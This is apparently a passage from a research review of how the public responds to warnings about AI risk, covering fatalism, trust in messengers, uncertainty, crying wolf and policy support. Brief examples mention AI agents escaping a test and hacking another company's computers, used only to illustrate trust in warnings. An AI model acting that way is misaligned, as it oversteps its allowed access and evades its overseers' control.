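Another possibility is that participants were thinking about the epidemic as a whole. If each patient infects two others, people can stop the spread by halving their contacts, but if each infects five, they have to cut their contacts by four fifths. Someone who doubted the public would manage the larger cut could reasonably see less point in making the effort. The experiment also took place during an unusual few days and measured what people said they were willing to do, and many may have behaved differently.

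### A gloomy message about the climate

Climate change is more like AI risk than HIV is, because one person's choices barely affect the outcome. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to cause negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

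Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for various policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task to have real trees planted. On each page, they had to find all the numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any of the other 10 interventions, but participants in that group planted fewer trees than the control group. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who initially doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it. Researchers' verdict on the message would therefore have depended on whether they measured only sharing or only tree planting.

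Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but they did not measure whether participants thought so. A simpler explanation is that participants may have run out of patience before the final task, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time taken, some interventions still had negative effects, but five others now appeared to increase tree planting. Sharing a fact also takes almost no effort, so a message could increase sharing without making anyone willing to do tedious work.

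Any participants who found the task futile may have been right. A typical person in a rich country causes several tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, while eight fully grown trees absorb only 80 to 320 kilograms by the researchers' own figures.

A British team that took part in the tournament also asked its 418 participants how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. In a 2026 analysis that adjusted for the other emotions, people who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. The team suggests that dread may be a very intense fear that discourages people. Helplessness did not significantly predict policy support, and the ten emotions together did not significantly predict how many trees people planted.

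The result is correlational, so it cannot show that fear increases support or that dread reduces it. It's also fragile. Fear and dread are so similar that a statistical model may not separate them reliably, and small quirks in the data can then give their estimated effects opposite signs. The team tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and with 30 tests, one or two will usually look significant by chance. Together, the emotions and gender explained only about 5 percent of the variation in policy support.

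### Whether people think AI can be stopped

Most Americans seem to expect very powerful AI, whether or not they want it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, in which 67 percent expected "superhuman AI" to be developed and 23 percent expected it to be prevented. Yet just under two thirds supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it was proven safe. At least about three in ten respondents must therefore have both expected superhuman AI and supported a pause.

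Bryson Gillette refers to the "perceived inevitability" of advanced AI, but the survey asked what would happen, not what could be prevented. Someone may expect superhuman AI because they think governments could stop it but won't. The 23 percent are also hard to interpret because they include both people who expected technical obstacles to prevent superhuman AI and people who expected governments to prevent it. All respondents had first read that several companies intended to build it, which may have made it seem more inevitable.

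Respondents who knew more about current AI were less likely to expect superhuman AI to be prevented. Of those who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 77 percent expected superhuman AI to be developed, compared with 54 percent of those who scored badly. The high scorers also tended to favour stronger regulation, so their expectation had evidently not made them give up on regulation. However, people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were more likely than adults overall to expect prevention (36 percent compared with 23 percent).

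The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which presented the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). There appears to be no comparable survey from 2026, and none from either year that asked people how much a particular policy would reduce the risk.

No experiment on AI messages seems to have measured fatalism as an outcome, though fatalism might explain some of the results. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them of all the themes, and risks to jobs and children had the most. People might have ignored the extinction messages because they thought nothing could be done, but they might equally have found them implausible or too remote.

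In another experiment, from March 2024, researchers told different groups of Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given later ones. They may have disbelieved the date, or believed it and seen no point in worrying. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but focused on what participants knew about AI and automation and what they believed about the economic effects.

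### Asking for two probabilities

When researchers ask people for the chance of a catastrophe with and without a stated action, as in the federal agency example, they can also measure how futile people think the action is. The smaller the gap between a person's two estimates, the less they think the action would achieve.

Suppose the action is a treaty, signed by all the leading AI powers by 2030, that limits the training of the most powerful systems. Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent without the treaty and 12 percent with it. She then reads an article about how fast AI is advancing and how easily countries could cheat, and raises her estimates to 40 and 38 percent. The table compares this article's effect with that of an article that persuades her only that advanced AI is twice as dangerous as she thought.

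| | Without treaty | With treaty | Gap | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 40% |
| After the article on speed and cheating | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 5% |
| After the article on danger alone | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 40% |

Both articles double Ruth's estimate of the risk without a treaty, but the first cuts the treaty's apparent benefit to a quarter of what it was, while the second doubles it. If she thinks the treaty has a 50 percent chance of happening, her overall risk estimate starts at 16 percent and rises to 39 percent after the first article and 32 percent after the second. Measuring only her overall estimate would therefore make the first article look like the more effective warning, even though it made her more fatalistic.

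Ruth need not give up even though the gap has shrunk to 2 points. If the catastrophe is human extinction, reducing its probability by 2 percentage points saves, on average, 160 million of the world's eight billion people, so she may still support the treaty wholeheartedly. Researchers therefore need to ask separately whether she feels helpless, whether she supports the treaty, and whether she thinks her own efforts could help bring it about.

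The two questions have to describe the action precisely. If they mention only "a treaty", an article about cheating might lead Ruth to imagine a weaker one, and her gap would shrink even if her opinion of a well-enforced treaty stayed the same.

People who write 50 percent to mean "no idea" are a bigger problem. If they give that answer to both questions, their gap is zero and they look like complete fatalists. Kerwin's interviewers asked anyone who answered 50 percent whether they were just unsure and, if so, asked for their best guess. Some people may give a negative gap, for example because they think a treaty would hold back careful companies and help reckless ones. These people believe the action matters a great deal, so researchers shouldn't count them as fatalists.

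Asking both questions together may lead people to think the second answer should be lower, but comparing the gap between their answers with the gap in a control group mostly removes this effect.

A small gap may also be accurate. The treaty could come too late, or countries could break it in secret. The gap could also be small because AI was never very dangerous, as Omar believes. If the treaty would in fact lower the risk only from 40 to 38 percent, the article on cheating informed Ruth correctly. A more hopeful article that restored her gap to 8 points would have misled her, even if it persuaded her to sign a petition.

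Nobody can check the gap directly, because people will see what happens either with the treaty or without it, but not both. In Malawi, participants' fatalism rested on an estimate that was nearly a thousand times too high, and Kerwin could correct it with one published figure. No such figure exists for an AI treaty, but researchers can ask people why they think the gap is small. Some may think the most powerful AI systems can be trained on a home computer, which is a factual mistake that a good article could correct. Others may doubt that rival governments would let inspectors into their data centers, which is a political judgment that may well be right.

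## Trust in the messenger and in institutions

Few readers can check a claim about AI for themselves, so the effect of a warning depends partly on who gives it and on what readers already think of the institutions it describes. For example, to judge whether an AI treaty would work, readers of an article about how governments might cheat on it have to decide how far to trust those governments and whether to believe the writer.

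### One message, several kinds of trust

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company and says in an interview that one of its AI agents escaped a test, that her managers ignored it, and that government inspectors acted only after she called them. Ruth, who hears the interview, may trust the engineer more, and the company and its agents less. Her trust in the inspectors could go either way, because they acted on the tip but had missed the problem themselves. If researchers surveyed Ruth and asked only how much she trusted "the people in charge of AI", her answer would combine these changes and might show no change at all.

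Trust in a single organisation can also rise in one respect and fall in another. If the company had disclosed the escape itself, Ruth might have thought it more honest than before but less competent.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey that asked 1,099 American adults about several kinds of trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.1 in governments, 3.4 in companies and 4.0 in large language models. People who trusted one tended to trust the others, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.7. But these kinds of trust were related differently to support for restricting AI. The table compares people who differ by one standard deviation in one kind of trust but are alike in the other two and in background.

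| One standard deviation more trust in | Support for slowing AI development | Support for banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 |

If these relationships were causal, a warning that lowered trust in both government and companies by one standard deviation would change support for a slowdown by only 0.04. Researchers who saw such a small change might conclude that the warning had no effect.

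The survey cannot show that the relationships with trust are causal. Distrust may make people see more danger, or the reverse. When Bullock and colleagues also controlled for perceived risk, these relationships all weakened, and perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies.

The result for trust in government is the least certain. Two of the three questions used to measure it were about whether governments are able to regulate AI, and someone can believe that without trusting them to do it well. Without the adjustment for other kinds of trust, the measure had almost no correlation with support for either policy. Only one question was directly about trust in governments, and people who expressed more trust on it were less favourable to a slowdown, probably because they also tended to trust companies and AI.

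### When more trust is a mistake

Greater public trust in an AI company or a regulator is an improvement only if the institution deserves it. How much a source's warning should change a reader's estimate of the danger depends on how often the source warns about real dangers and how often it warns about harmless things. The table applies the odds formula for updating beliefs to three invented sources. Ruth starts by estimating a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous.

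| Source | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Ruth's estimate after a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful inspector | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Habitual alarmist | 95% | 90% | 11% | 5% |
| Reluctant insider | 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |

The alarmist catches nearly every dangerous system, but Ruth learns little from his warnings because he also warns about nearly every safe one. The insider misses most dangerous systems, so her silence is not very reassuring. But she hardly ever warns about a safe one, so Ruth should take her warnings very seriously.

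Researchers could turn this into an experiment by showing some participants the same warning but randomly varying the source's record, for example by saying that the source had warned about 80 of 100 dangerous systems and 20 of 100 safe ones. Other participants would read a reassuring report from the same source. If trust follows reliability, people's estimates should move much further after the insider's warning than after the alarmist's. If estimates move equally in all the groups, people are responding to the warning and ignoring its source.

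The researchers could also vary the source's interests by telling some participants that the inspector earns a bonus for each problem she finds. An inspector paid this way will probably warn about safe systems more often, so participants should give her warnings less weight. The researchers can predict only the direction of this change, because nobody knows how much a bonus would affect her judgment.

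People seem to consider a source's interests when deciding whether to trust it. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites research by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that corrections of political rumours worked better when they came from an unlikely partisan source. But people also trust sources for weaker reasons. The 2024 paper's own experiment tested warning labels on false information and found that labels attributed to AI reduced trust in the information most, although an earlier study had found AI labels the least effective and fact-checkers' labels the most. Several participants explained that they trusted AI more than other sources.

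### Admitting uncertainty

An honest warning about AI has to admit a great deal of uncertainty, and many communicators fear that this will make their audience trust them less. *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) advises them to admit it anyway. Its rules are to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance (which gives weak evidence the same weight as strong), disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

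Communicating uncertainty as a range of numbers does little to reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the combined effect sizes, compared with the plain figure.

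| Effect on | Range of numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seems | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving the range hardly affected trust in the source. It slightly reduced trust in the figure, which is sensible if people hadn't realised the figure was uncertain. The vague sentence reduced trust more, perhaps because it leaves readers to guess how far off the figure might be. Adding "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, but people didn't seem to notice that the word meant anything.

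Trust in a figure was only loosely related to its reliability. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the uncertainty around a figure. Halving it raised trust in the figure slightly, by 0.23, but doubling it had no detectable effect. Participants may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow.

The findings also held outside the laboratory. Among 1,531 BBC News website readers who answered questions about an article on unemployment, those who saw a range around the unemployment rate trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who did not. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

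These were all measurements of the present, with fairly narrow ranges. An honest range for the chance of an AI catastrophe might run from 0.1 to 20 percent and would reflect disagreement among experts, not sampling error. Some experiments have found that conflicting expert claims reduce credibility, so the results for unemployment may not carry over.

Blastland's rules cover more than giving a range, and Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested all five together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. They rewrote official texts that promoted COVID-19 vaccines or a new nuclear power plant, adding drawbacks, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and corrections of common misunderstandings. In the vaccine experiment, 1,959 British adults trusted the two versions about equally. In the nuclear experiment, with 1,034 adults, the rewritten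 text scored slightly higher on trust in the information (by 0.17) and in its producers (by 0.20).

In both experiments, most of the difference in trust came from people who doubted vaccines or nuclear power, who trusted the balanced text more. Only the 14 percent who were most enthusiastic about vaccines trusted the persuasive text more, and the difference was slight. If AI warnings work the same way, a one-sided article would lose the most trust among sceptics, the readers its writer most wants to reach. But both persuasive texts promoted a technology, and a text that warns against one might have a different effect.

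The persuasive nuclear text produced more support for the power plant than the balanced text did, even though people trusted it less. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised it, or the balanced text may have lowered it by mentioning real drawbacks. Similarly, in the Oxford experiment on AI articles, the fear article was the least credible but raised perceived risk the most. A campaigner who measures only persuasion would therefore choose the less trusted text, which might make people less likely to believe the campaigner's next warning.

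### What tornado warnings show about crying wolf

People may also take a warning less seriously if the last one didn't come true. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people than an otherwise similar one elsewhere. Warning less often would reduce false alarms, but forecasters would miss more tornadoes or warn about them later. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the numbers of lives saved and lost would be about equal, so the National Weather Service could not reduce deaths by becoming more or less cautious.

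Lower trust is a plausible explanation for the extra deaths. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who considered the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Missed tornadoes also reduce trust, so an agency cannot protect its reputation by staying silent.

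However, people barely notice how often warnings fail. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves in a recent storm. Yet 65 percent of residents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, and the actual false alarm ratio did not predict their ratings after controlling for other factors. If people can't tell that their county has more false alarms, it is hard to see how false alarms made them complacent. Perhaps they learn from experience without being able to estimate the rate, or the counties differ in some other way.

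Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. On average, participants estimated that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, while the true average for their counties was about 87 percent. The true ratio did not predict whether they had taken action. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. They also tended to agree that false alarms made them more likely to follow future warnings. But many also agreed that false alarms made them more critical, so some may have agreed with whatever the survey said.

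LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, avoided the problem of comparing different counties by running an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, people followed the advice less often when it included nine more false alarms, for a total of 38 in 56 recommendations. The effect was moderate. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports that, in a similar game, false alarms undermined flat recommendations more than probabilities, because flat recommendations conveyed false certainty. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the advantages of both.

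### Warnings about a harm that has not happened

Most AI warnings have no deadline, unlike a tornado warning, which names a place and a time that people can check by evening. Suppose a warning says AI has a steady 10 percent chance per decade of causing a catastrophe, and Ruth thinks this is as likely to be true as the view that AI has no chance of causing one. Five years without a catastrophe should lower her confidence in the warning from 50 to 49 percent, because such a period was likely either way. If the warning had put the chance at 90 percent within five years, her confidence in it should fall to 9 percent. Quiet years therefore discredit confident short-term predictions far more than modest ones, provided that people remember what the warning said. Someone who warns of a catastrophe "soon" instead of giving "a 10 percent chance this decade" may lose more trust than the evidence warrants.

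Warnings of extinction can only prove false or remain unresolved as long as people are alive to check them, so it is fairer to judge those who make them by their nearer-term predictions, such as what AI agents will do in tests next year.

Prevention also makes it harder to judge whether past warnings were right. If a warning leads to a new law and no catastrophe follows, the law may have worked or the danger may never have existed. People who issue warnings can reduce this uncertainty by saying beforehand what they expect with and without the law, and which signs of trouble should appear even if the law succeeds. For example, inspectors who stop a dangerous system should be able to show what it did in tests.

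The public may listen to explanations of why a warning didn't come true. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, the largest group described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course. Another 35 percent described a warning with no good basis, and a few mentioned lies. To test whether this distinction affects trust, researchers could tell all participants about an earlier AI warning that didn't come true, but vary the reason given. One group would read that engineers had found and fixed the fault, another that the warning's author had given the event only a 10 percent chance, and a third that the author had misread the data. Trust in the author's next warning should fall most in the third group.

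### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

People can reject a warning for reasons other than distrust. In 2023, AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey, researchers asked 1,101 Americans recruited online whether they agreed with the statement and why. They sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

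| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was to how the statement ranked the risk. Someone can consider AI dangerous and still think nuclear war or climate change is more urgent, so it would be wrong to count everyone who disagreed as unconvinced of the danger. Some of those who ruled out extinction also expected other serious harms. Only two people objected that AI has no physical body, the mistake Ruth made before she read the article about the AI agent.

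Suspicion of the signatories was not among the main themes. That is only weak evidence that suspicion played no part, since people asked about a statement tend to discuss its content. People also often don't know why they believe something, and may give a respectable reason for a reaction they had before thinking about it.

No published experiment appears to have compared the same warning about catastrophic AI risk from the head of an AI company, a departing employee, an academic and an official. A 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans used a suitable design to study information about AI's effect on the environment. It varied whether the information was positive or negative and whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. The same design, with company heads added as messengers, could test whether people give a warning more weight when the speaker has an interest in reassuring them.

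Some campaigners worry that AI warnings fail because most of the people giving them are men who work in technology, and other people don't identify with them. The available surveys give this idea little support. In the sample that Bullock and colleagues analysed, women were more favourable than men to both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, though this doesn't show how they would have responded to other messengers.

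### Company warnings as candour or promotion

AI companies' own warnings are the hardest to interpret. They could be sincere, since a company that calls its product dangerous may lose customers and invite lawsuits and regulation, and would presumably do so only if it were worried. They could also be promotional. A warning that "our next model may be too powerful to control" can also lead investors to expect a very powerful model, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than the company that asked for them.

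Of the three invented sources, the reluctant insider resembles a candid company and the habitual alarmist resembles a promotional one. Ruth's estimate should rise from 10 percent to 63 percent if the company is candid, or to 11 percent if it is promotional. If she considers the two equally likely before the warning, her estimate should rise to 13 percent, not to about halfway between 11 and 63, because promotional companies warn so much more often that the warning itself is strong evidence that the company is promotional. This assumes that candid companies rarely warn. If they warned as often as the careful inspector, her estimate would rise to about 15 percent.

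Evidence about which kind of company she is dealing with could therefore matter more to Ruth than another warning. Specific, embarrassing admissions are better evidence of candour than general statements about power. For example, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked another company was embarrassing, but it would show less candour if the victim had been about to reveal the attack anyway. Internal documents would also be useful, because a company that believes its warnings should describe the same danger to its engineers and investors as to the public.

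Researchers could also check when companies issue warnings. Candid warnings should follow bad test results and become milder after good ones, while promotional warnings should cluster around product launches and fundraising regardless of the results. Researchers could learn even more from actions that go against a company's interests, such as delaying a profitable product or supporting a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown are consistent with both candor and self-interest, since a slowdown would cost the leading companies revenue but might also protect their lead.

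An executive may sincerely fear AI and also notice that saying so attracts investors. A promotional motive doesn't make a warning false, but it does mean the company would have said the same thing if its systems were safe, so readers have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as the results of outside tests.

Seventy-four percent of Americans place little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and many probably assume the worst about their motives. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same warning from a company and randomly telling each one either that the company had just delayed a product at great cost or that it had just begun raising money. They should then ask separately about the company's honesty, its competence and the danger itself. Someone who learns of the delay may reasonably conclude that the company is more honest, that its systems are more dangerous,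 and that it is less able to control them than they had thought.

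## Policy support and action

Campaigners usually warn people about AI because they want new laws, so they often judge a warning by whether it raises support for regulation. Support may rise because readers have understood the danger and think a law would reduce it, or because they feel uneasy about AI and agree with anything that sounds protective. In the Oxford experiment, the fear, hope and mixed articles all raised support for a federal agency, although they left readers with different views of the risk.

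Three tests help distinguish informed support from general unease. A message that informs people should increase their support for policies that address the harm it describes, but not for unrelated ones. People should still support those policies after hearing a drawback and a counterargument, unless the counterargument is good. At least some people should also act, for example by signing a petition, though action is better evidence of conviction than of understanding because misinformed people also sign petitions.

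### Support for the right policies

Suppose researchers measure support for four policies after some people read Ruth's article about the AI agent that broke into another company's computers and others watch the ominous clip. The table shows invented changes in support, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

| Policy | After the article | After the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Outside safety tests before release | +8 | +8 |
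| Duty to report incidents | +7 | +7 |
| Labels on AI-made pictures | 0 | +7 |
| Tax on companies that replace workers with AI | +1 | +8 |

Support for the two relevant policies rises by an average of 7.5 points after both the article and the clip. Support for the other two rises by an average of 0.5 points after the article and 7.5 after the clip. Researchers can subtract the second average from the first, which gives 7 points for the article and zero for the clip.

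A fall in support for some policy would be even more telling. Ruth might have favoured a ban on humanoid robots when she believed that an AI needs a robot body to do damage. The article should weaken her support for that ban, while general alarm would strengthen it.

The American experiment on information about AI and the environment came close to this design. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some participants a paragraph on how AI could reduce energy use in buildings. Others read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read neither. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the table shows the differences from the control group.

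| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's expected effect on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

According to the paper's summary, the positive text lowered support for regulation, but the combined result narrowly missed statistical significance. Only the version attributed to a news article had a significant effect (−6.0 points). The positive text mainly raised support for the subsidy, which concerned the same technology, and barely changed views of AI's effect on humanity. The negative text changed those views much more, which could reflect general unease, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that this text was also about AI more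 broadly. They did not ask about an unrelated rule, such as one on AI in hiring, so the experiment can't show whether readers wanted more regulation of every kind.

Both texts drew on published research, but they shifted support for regulation in opposite directions. Someone who read both would know more than someone who read only one, and might not change their mind about regulation. Participants who read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. They may have discovered how much they didn't know, which is a good reason to measure knowledge with a quiz instead of asking people how informed they feel.

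The large experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy gave mixed results on this test. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a short speech by an invented politician about automation and AI. An optimistic speech promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, a pessimistic speech predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced speech combined the two. The pessimistic speech raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 points.

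Participants then chose from nine policies. A tax on robots was more popular after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, while tax credits for innovation gained support after the optimistic and balanced speeches. These results fit the content of the speeches. But all three speeches, including the one that promised new jobs, raised support for redistribution, education and limits on big technology companies by similar, small amounts. Participants could tick as many policies as they liked, so the speeches may just have made them tick more boxes, a form of response bias.

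Battiston and colleagues also measured knowledge. Only 24 percent of the control group chose the correct answer, that language models work by prediction, even though participants could earn money for correct answers. Random guessing among the three options would have produced about 33 percent. Participants answered these questions before the speeches, so the quiz can't show whether anyone learned from them. Everyone who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they knew what the politician had claimed, whether or not it was true.

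*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a trial that ran in June 2026, is better suited to this test. According to its registration, it randomly assigned people to different videos and measured support for AI regulation separately from support for redistribution in general.

Opinion on one policy can also shift without a general change in attitudes toward AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March, while their broader views of AI remained stable. Rising electricity prices are a more likely cause of the shift than warnings about AI.

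### Costs and counterarguments

Many people will support a safety law if nobody mentions a drawback. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but they weren't asked what they would give up for more regulation. AIPI, an advocacy group, notes in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that polls have rarely measured how people weigh AI policies against their trade-offs.

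Some recent polls do mention a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, a large majority favoured independent safety benchmarks for AI models even if these slowed development, and 81 percent put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But 69 percent also considered it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of the respondents must have held both views. The poll did not establish which they would give up. In an April survey that did require a choice, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead in AI might pass to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

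In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose repeatedly between two invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, a difference about four times as large as those for the other two features.

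People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, which is consistent with beliefs about risk affecting policy views. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not change anyone's beliefs, so people who prefer caution in general may have given cautious answers to both questions. Participants did distinguish between uses of AI. They preferred international rules most clearly for AI in warfare, where one country's decisions affect others, and had no clear preference about whether governments or companies should regulate AI at work.

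Asking people to choose between "safety" and "innovation" still only offers them two attractive words, so a better question would give amounts. For example, researchers could describe a testing law to each participant, varying whether it would cost a household $20 or $200 a year and whether it would catch three or nine in ten dangerous models. If a warning has helped people understand the issue, it should raise their support most for the $20 law that catches nine in ten. If it has only alarmed them, it may raise their support just as much for the $200 law that catches three in ten.

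The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland ran the most thorough test of counterarguments. In the summer of 2025, it gave 1,202 American adults a briefing on AI and arguments for and against several policies. Experts from each side had checked the material. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a test before use. Participants read five arguments on each side, including the warning that companies would pass their costs on to consumers. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59 to 69 percent found each opposing argument convincing, while 77 to 84 percent found each supporting argument convincing. In the end, 79 percent favoured the proposal.

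At least 53 percent must have found both the most popular argument against the proposal, that officials would build their own biases into the tests, and the most popular arguments for it convincing. They may have weighed the two sides carefully, or they may call almost any sensible-sounding argument convincing. Answers to the full questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggest that some of the support was lukewarm. Only 70 percent rated the proposal above 5 ("just tolerable") on a scale from 0 to 10, so at least 9 percent favoured a law they considered tolerable at best.

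All participants saw both sets of arguments, so the survey shows that support was high afterwards but not whether the counterarguments reduced it. Testing that would require a random group to answer without reading the counterarguments. The choice of policies may also have raised support. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports two-thirds support in both parties for all the programme's AI proposals in nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed. But *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) explains that the programme had picked questions that drew support from both parties in earlier surveys. Less popular ideas for regulating AI might have done much worse.

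Informed support for a policy can also fall after a counterargument. Someone who learns that a law would exempt the most dangerous systems, for example, should like it less. Researchers could therefore give some people a strong counterargument and others a weak one. Informed supporters should respond much more to the strong one, whereas people who are merely anxious about AI may ignore both or be persuaded by both.

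### A danger that feels close

People may also fail to support a policy because the danger seems remote. The As-If Machine, an AI writing tool, is meant to change this by helping people write a story about their own lives in which the danger has become real. Users answer questions about their circumstances, and the tool generates an opening scene and suggests ways to continue as they type. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of the tool on two subjects other than AI risk. In a trial with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the other, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

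The comparison groups either read an expert's text on the same subject or used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the tool's effects in standard deviations.

| Effect of the tool | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
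| Policy support, against the expert's text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The tool made both dangers feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed policy support much more in the satellite trial. A campaigner who measured only closeness would have expected the two stories to work equally well. The measures may explain part of the difference, because Ashkinaze and colleagues asked two policy questions in the science trial and seven in the satellite trial, and the seven were more sensitive. Most Americans also already support science, which leaves less room for a story to increase their support.

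In the science trial, the tool's effect on policy support came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. They may have learned how training grants affect waiting times, or they may have been easier to sway.

A story that begins with the disaster doesn't show how likely the disaster is. The developers demonstrate the tool's setup with a scenario in which gravity stops working. Six minutes of writing might make that scenario feel closer too, but that feeling would not be a reason to support a law.

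### From support to signatures

Signing a petition takes a little effort and often requires giving a name, so it is a stricter test of conviction than a survey answer. In the experiment with the politician's speeches, participants could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. Almost 43 percent of participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

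Some signatures may be missing because the polling company did not allow a link next to the question, so participants had to wait until the end of the survey to sign. Some participants may also not have wanted to sign publicly.

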